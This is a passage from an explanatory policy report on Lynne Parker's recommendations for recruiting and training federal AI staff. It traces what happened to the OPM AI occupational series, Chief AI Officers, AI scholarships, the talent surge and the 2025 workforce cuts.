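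Parker was at OSTP when Trump signed both orders, but the published accounts of the apprenticeship plan and the Talent Strategy credit the three departments and do not mention her. The Labor Department's view of how AI would affect jobs was still close to hers. Its chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, told a conference that month that fears of displacement were "overstated", according to Nextgov's *Education and workforce training form core of national AI strategy*. He said many employers were keeping the same number of workers and doing more with them. He also called AI literacy the first priority for training, though "not the entire answer".

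Later that August, the Labor Department encouraged states to use federal workforce grants for AI literacy. In February 2026 it released a voluntary AI literacy framework for training providers, covering how AI works, what it is useful for, how to instruct it, how to check its output and how to use it responsibly. These are the skills workers would need, given Parker's 2024 view of who loses out. But a framework like this does not pay for courses or certify that anyone has learned the material.

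A general course may also be a poor fit for particular jobs. Brent Orrell, a former acting assistant labor secretary now at the American Enterprise Institute, told GovCIO Media & Research that it is hard to design job training centrally because businesses need different things. He still thought a central resource could help because people need to learn to work effectively with AI, which takes more than technical skill.

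The National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium, led by Miami Dade College, provided 7,000 hours of AI training to more than 450 community college instructors in less than a year, an NSF spokesperson told the outlet. If that total counts each instructor's hours separately, the average was about 15 hours per instructor. The instructors came from 180 colleges in 40 states, so they could reach many adult students, but the figures do not include how many workers they have taught.

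The Labor Department also planned an AI Workforce Research Hub to track AI's effects on employment using up-to-date labour market data. Stockton said the hub would examine whether mass displacement was happening and use the findings to develop policy. For young people, it would need to track hiring as well as layoffs, since the American and French studies both found that the change was mainly in who gets hired.

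## How did Parker want the government to recruit and train AI staff, and what happened?

In 2019 Parker was content to let each federal agency train its own staff in AI. By 2023 she wanted common job categories, a shared description of AI skills and a senior AI official in every agency. Some of this happened, but mostly through work that Congress or the White House had already begun.

### From agency courses to common rules

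At the April 2019 event where she forecast that AI would change most jobs but eliminate few, Parker also discussed training for federal employees. Federal Times reported that the government had no overall strategy for preparing them for AI, but that agencies were "stepping up on their own" with short courses in IT, cybersecurity and AI. Parker said agencies were "best suited to create these training programs" because each knew its own work. According to GCN, a trade publication, she said the government had no holistic approach "at the moment".

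Her argument makes sense for training in particular tasks, since a weather forecaster and a benefits officer would use AI differently, but it works less well for an agency with no AI experts, which may not know what skills it lacks. There was also demand for central training. Three days before she spoke, the White House had opened the Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy, which taught basic cyber defence to federal employees from outside IT. GCN reported that about 1,500 people applied for the 25 places originally planned. Many of them probably couldn't get such training from their own agencies.

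When she left government in August 2022, Parker told Federal News Network about three efforts to bring in AI experts. OPM was working on an occupational series for AI, which is a job category with its own code and qualification standards. It was also identifying rotational programmes, which move people between agencies or bring them in for a limited time. The third effort was a new AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a General Services Administration (GSA) programme that places experts from industry and universities in agencies. Parker called the fellows programme "very successful" but gave no figures.

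None of these was a new proposal. Congress had already ordered the series, and a December 2020 executive order required the work on rotations.

Her own proposals came on May 16, 2023, when she testified to the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee. She was back at the University of Tennessee and spoke only for herself. Her written statement, *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (2023), has ten recommendations. Five concern how agencies should plan, fund and govern their use of AI. A sixth was to fund the NAIRR, partly because some of the researchers it helped might later work for the government. The other four were about staffing:

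- OPM should finish the AI occupational series and put enough resources into the work.
- Congress should order a national framework describing AI jobs and the knowledge and skills each requires.
- Congress should direct every agency to "hire and resource" a Chief AI Officer.
- Congress should create a council of these officers to coordinate how agencies govern and use AI.

### The occupational series

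Parker wanted a series because so few colleges offered degrees in AI. An agency hiring an accountant can look for an accounting degree, but many people with AI skills had degrees in other subjects. A series would give agencies a common standard for judging them.

She was right about the degrees. NSF found in a 2024 report that only 67 American universities and colleges, less than 2 percent of the total, offered a degree or certificate in AI at the start of that year. No historically Black college or university did, although two offered a minor or concentration.

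Congress had given OPM the job in the AI in Government Act of 2020, more than two years before Parker testified. The Act also set up an AI centre at GSA, which may be the expansion of GSA's work proposed in a bill she had mentioned in 2019. According to the copy of the statute on Syfert, OPM had four duties and 18 months to carry them out, which put the deadline in late June 2022.

| Duty | What OPM produced | Date |
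|---|---|---|
| Identify the key skills for AI jobs | A list of 43 general and 14 technical competencies | July 2023 |
| Create an AI series, or update an existing one | Guidance that lets agencies add "(AI)" to job titles | April 2024 |
| Estimate the number of AI employees at each agency | An estimate | By April 2024 |
| Forecast the number each agency will need in two and five years | A forecast | By April 2024 |

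OPM sent Congress a plan in December 2021 but then fell behind on it. In September 2023, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, complained in *The Federal Government Is Falling Behind on AI Skills* that OPM had failed to complete three of the four tasks. GAO found the same that December. OPM officials told GAO that a single occupational series did not suit agencies' needs because AI work affects many occupations. They also blamed the delay on competing demands from Congress.

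OPM gave a good reason for keeping AI workers in their existing job series. An engineer who builds vision systems for drones and a health scientist who analyses disease data may both use machine learning, but neither could easily do the other's job. In Hinton (2024), *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, an OPM associate director told agencies they could use titles such as "Data Scientist (AI)". One test of whether a position involves AI work is whether AI takes up at least 25 percent of the employee's time. The AI title is for positions where it takes up most of the time, so some people who do AI work won't have "AI" in their title.

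OPM and GAO disagreed over whether this was enough. Hinton wrote that the guidance met the law's requirements. A month later, GAO accepted the estimate and forecast but found that OPM had neither created nor updated a series, so it kept its recommendation open. OPM has since reported, in its *Appendix* to a budget request, that it has finished the work and is sending GAO the evidence. The law allows OPM to update an existing series instead of creating one, but an optional label is a minimal update, even with the advice on assessing applicants that came with it.

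No separate AI series appears to exist in 2026. The federal careers site GoGovernment directs people looking for AI jobs to existing series, such as Data Science (1560). In April 2026, OPM proposed reducing the number of series by merging 115 of them into broader ones (Hinton 2026, *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series*). Most were tiny or outdated, such as bowling equipment repair, which had two employees. OPM also plans to redesign the wider system around modern work and emerging technologies, so it could still add an AI series.

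OPM has found another way to deal with the problem Parker described. Its new standards for technology jobs drop degree requirements, and it wants agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on self-assessments, according to a Nextgov/FCW article quoted by the research blog beSpacific. If the tests are good, it matters much less that few colleges offer AI degrees.

### The skills framework

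Parker modeled her proposed skills framework on the NICE Framework for cybersecurity, developed under the leadership of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NICE Framework breaks cybersecurity work into tasks and lists the knowledge and skills needed for them. Students can use it to see what to learn, and employers can use its terms in job advertisements. Parker wanted the AI version, the "National Initiative for AI Education Framework", to serve the whole country as well as the government.

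Congress does not appear to have ordered one. The closest substitutes have narrower purposes. OPM's competencies and AI role descriptions, which include a test and evaluation specialist and a technology lawyer, are for federal hiring. NSF noted that the Defense Department added AI roles to its own cyber workforce framework in 2023. The Labor Department's 2026 AI literacy framework covers what any worker should know about AI, not what a specialist needs.

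The 2020 Act required OPM to list the competencies, and OPM had been planning the list since 2021. It was a coincidence that OPM published it less than two months after Parker's testimony.

### Chief AI Officers

Parker argued that running an agency's AI work takes different expertise from running its IT or data, but she would have let a chief information, data or technology officer also serve as Chief AI Officer where that suited the agency. The Chief AI Officer would write the agency's AI strategy and coordinate how it designed, bought and used AI. The council would bring these officers together, led jointly by NAIIO and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management.

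Much of this happened within a year. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and in March 2024 OMB created the role of Chief AI Officer in a memorandum to agencies. The officers had a council by that April, when the Executive Office of the President published *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). GAO checked 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

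Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his OMB kept the Chief AI Officers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). These positions are the closest match between Parker's staffing advice and what the government did. The main difference is that she wanted Congress to require them, whereas OMB created them by memorandum and could remove them by another.

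It is much harder to show that she caused it. The December 2020 order had already required each agency to name a "responsible AI official", and Parker presented the Chief AI Officer as the person to fill that role. Twelve days before her testimony, the White House had also announced that OMB would draft guidance on agencies' use of AI. Her testimony may have contributed, but the White House's 2024 account of the new posts does not credit her. She was at OSTP for much of 2025, but OMB issued the memoranda that kept the posts.

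### Scholarships and the talent surge

The 2019 executive order had encouraged agencies to prioritise AI in existing scholarships for service. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised NSF to start one specifically for AI. Students could receive up to three years of funding and would then have to work for the government for the same number of years. Congress also asked NSF to report on whether the programme was needed and feasible. Parker did not include the scholarship among her ten recommendations.

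In its 2024 report, NSF answered yes to both questions. It estimated that at least 10,000 federal personnel worked with AI or had specific AI skills. The figure was rough because federal personnel records had no code for AI work, so NSF had to combine related job series, estimates of the work people did and online profiles. Parker's job series would have helped NSF count these staff.

NSF then projected how many new AI workers agencies would need to hire in 2028. They would need 730 to 1,100 if the AI workforce grew by 17.6 percent over five years, or 2,300 to 3,400 if it doubled. NSF expected too few Americans with master's degrees and doctorates in AI to enter federal service. Five of the 11 people it interviewed at colleges said a scholarship would be an important incentive for their students, though colleges would also benefit from the funding. The White House backed the programme in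 April 2024, but only "pending the availability of funds".

Biden's 2023 order also launched a "talent surge" to hire people more quickly. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI and "AI-enabling" roles, the Executive Office of the President reported. The AI-enabling roles included lawyers, product managers and recruiters. Fellowship programmes and the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, expected to add 94 more people by that summer. That would bring the total to about 250, or 2.5 percent of NSF's estimate of the existing AI workforce. Agencies planned to hire another 500 by September 2025.

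The surge included the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the programme Parker had praised in 2022, which was on course to hire 34 people in 2024 for one-year terms. The U.S. Digital Corps, for people early in their careers, expected to hire 80 for two-year fellowships that lead to permanent jobs. Not all of these fellows were AI specialists.

OPM also let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for AI jobs in six existing fields, including data science and computer engineering. Agencies could then hire AI staff faster, without waiting for a new occupational series. They used this kind of authority in about 30 percent of their AI job announcements.

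### Cuts and new recruitment

Then the second Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Nearly 378,000 employees left in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to the GAO summary in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Some of those who left would have retired or changed jobs anyway, but GAO found that staff numbers fell by more than 10 percent at 18 of 22 major agencies.

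The cuts may have fallen heavily on the people hired in the surge. New federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which lasts up to three years at some agencies. Brookings found that at least a quarter of the AI-specific job listings it had identified since 2016 were from 2024 or later, so many AI specialists were probably still on probation when the cuts began. It could not determine how many lost their jobs.

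Hiring slowed as well. Agencies posted 318 technical jobs mentioning AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. From the start of 2025 to Brookings' report in April 2026, they posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

OPM lost more than 1,000 people, or 35 percent of its staff, between December 2024 and March 2026, HR Dive reported. GAO warned that this could worsen the agency's existing skills gaps. Parker had asked for OPM to have adequate resources for one AI job series, and the smaller agency is now rewriting the standards for all 604 federal job series.

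By 2026 the administration was recruiting technologists again. Its main new programme, the U.S. Tech Force, places engineers and other technologists in agencies for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the programme had about 500 engineers by November, roughly half its initial goal. Kupor, OPM's director, said it "is going really well". The figure covers engineers in general, so it doesn't show how many work on AI.

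OPM also told agencies to cover AI hiring in their 2027 staffing plans, according to Bordoloi (2026), *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring*. It set a goal that at least a third of hires from outside government be early in their careers. The Biden administration had also used several of OPM's methods, including job sites for students and shared job postings, according to Newhouse (2026), *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. It is hard to credit Parker with the revival, because she had left OSTP in August 2025 and both parties had been using similar methods for years.

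### Would a job series have made much difference?

A job series does little about the main reasons AI experts avoid government work. Brookings lists slow hiring, lower pay than the private sector and limited chances of promotion among the known barriers. The Executive Office of the President said in 2024 that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical jobs. None of Parker's ten recommendations dealt with pay, hiring speed or job security.

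The talent surge suggests that many people were interested in government AI jobs even without a series. In the month after Biden's order, applications for AI jobs through the government's technology fellowships and similar programmes rose by an average of 288 percent. Not all applicants would have been qualified, but the government had attracted them by advertising the work.

Job categories can still affect pay. Some federal employees qualify for higher "special rates," depending partly on their series, as Hinton explained in the 2024 guidance. A new AI series could have helped with pay, but only if OPM had also approved special rates for it. Clear labels also help applicants. Brookings found recent advertisements for jobs promoting AI adoption that did not mention AI or technology, which may have put off qualified people. Adding "(AI)" to the job titles would fix that without a new series.

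The objection is mostly right, because a series would not have protected AI staff from the 2025 cuts. But Parker had claimed only that it would help agencies identify people with the right skills. Job security is also a weakness of the Tech Force, whose members are due to leave after two years. A House bill reported in November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to Newhouse (2026), *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*.
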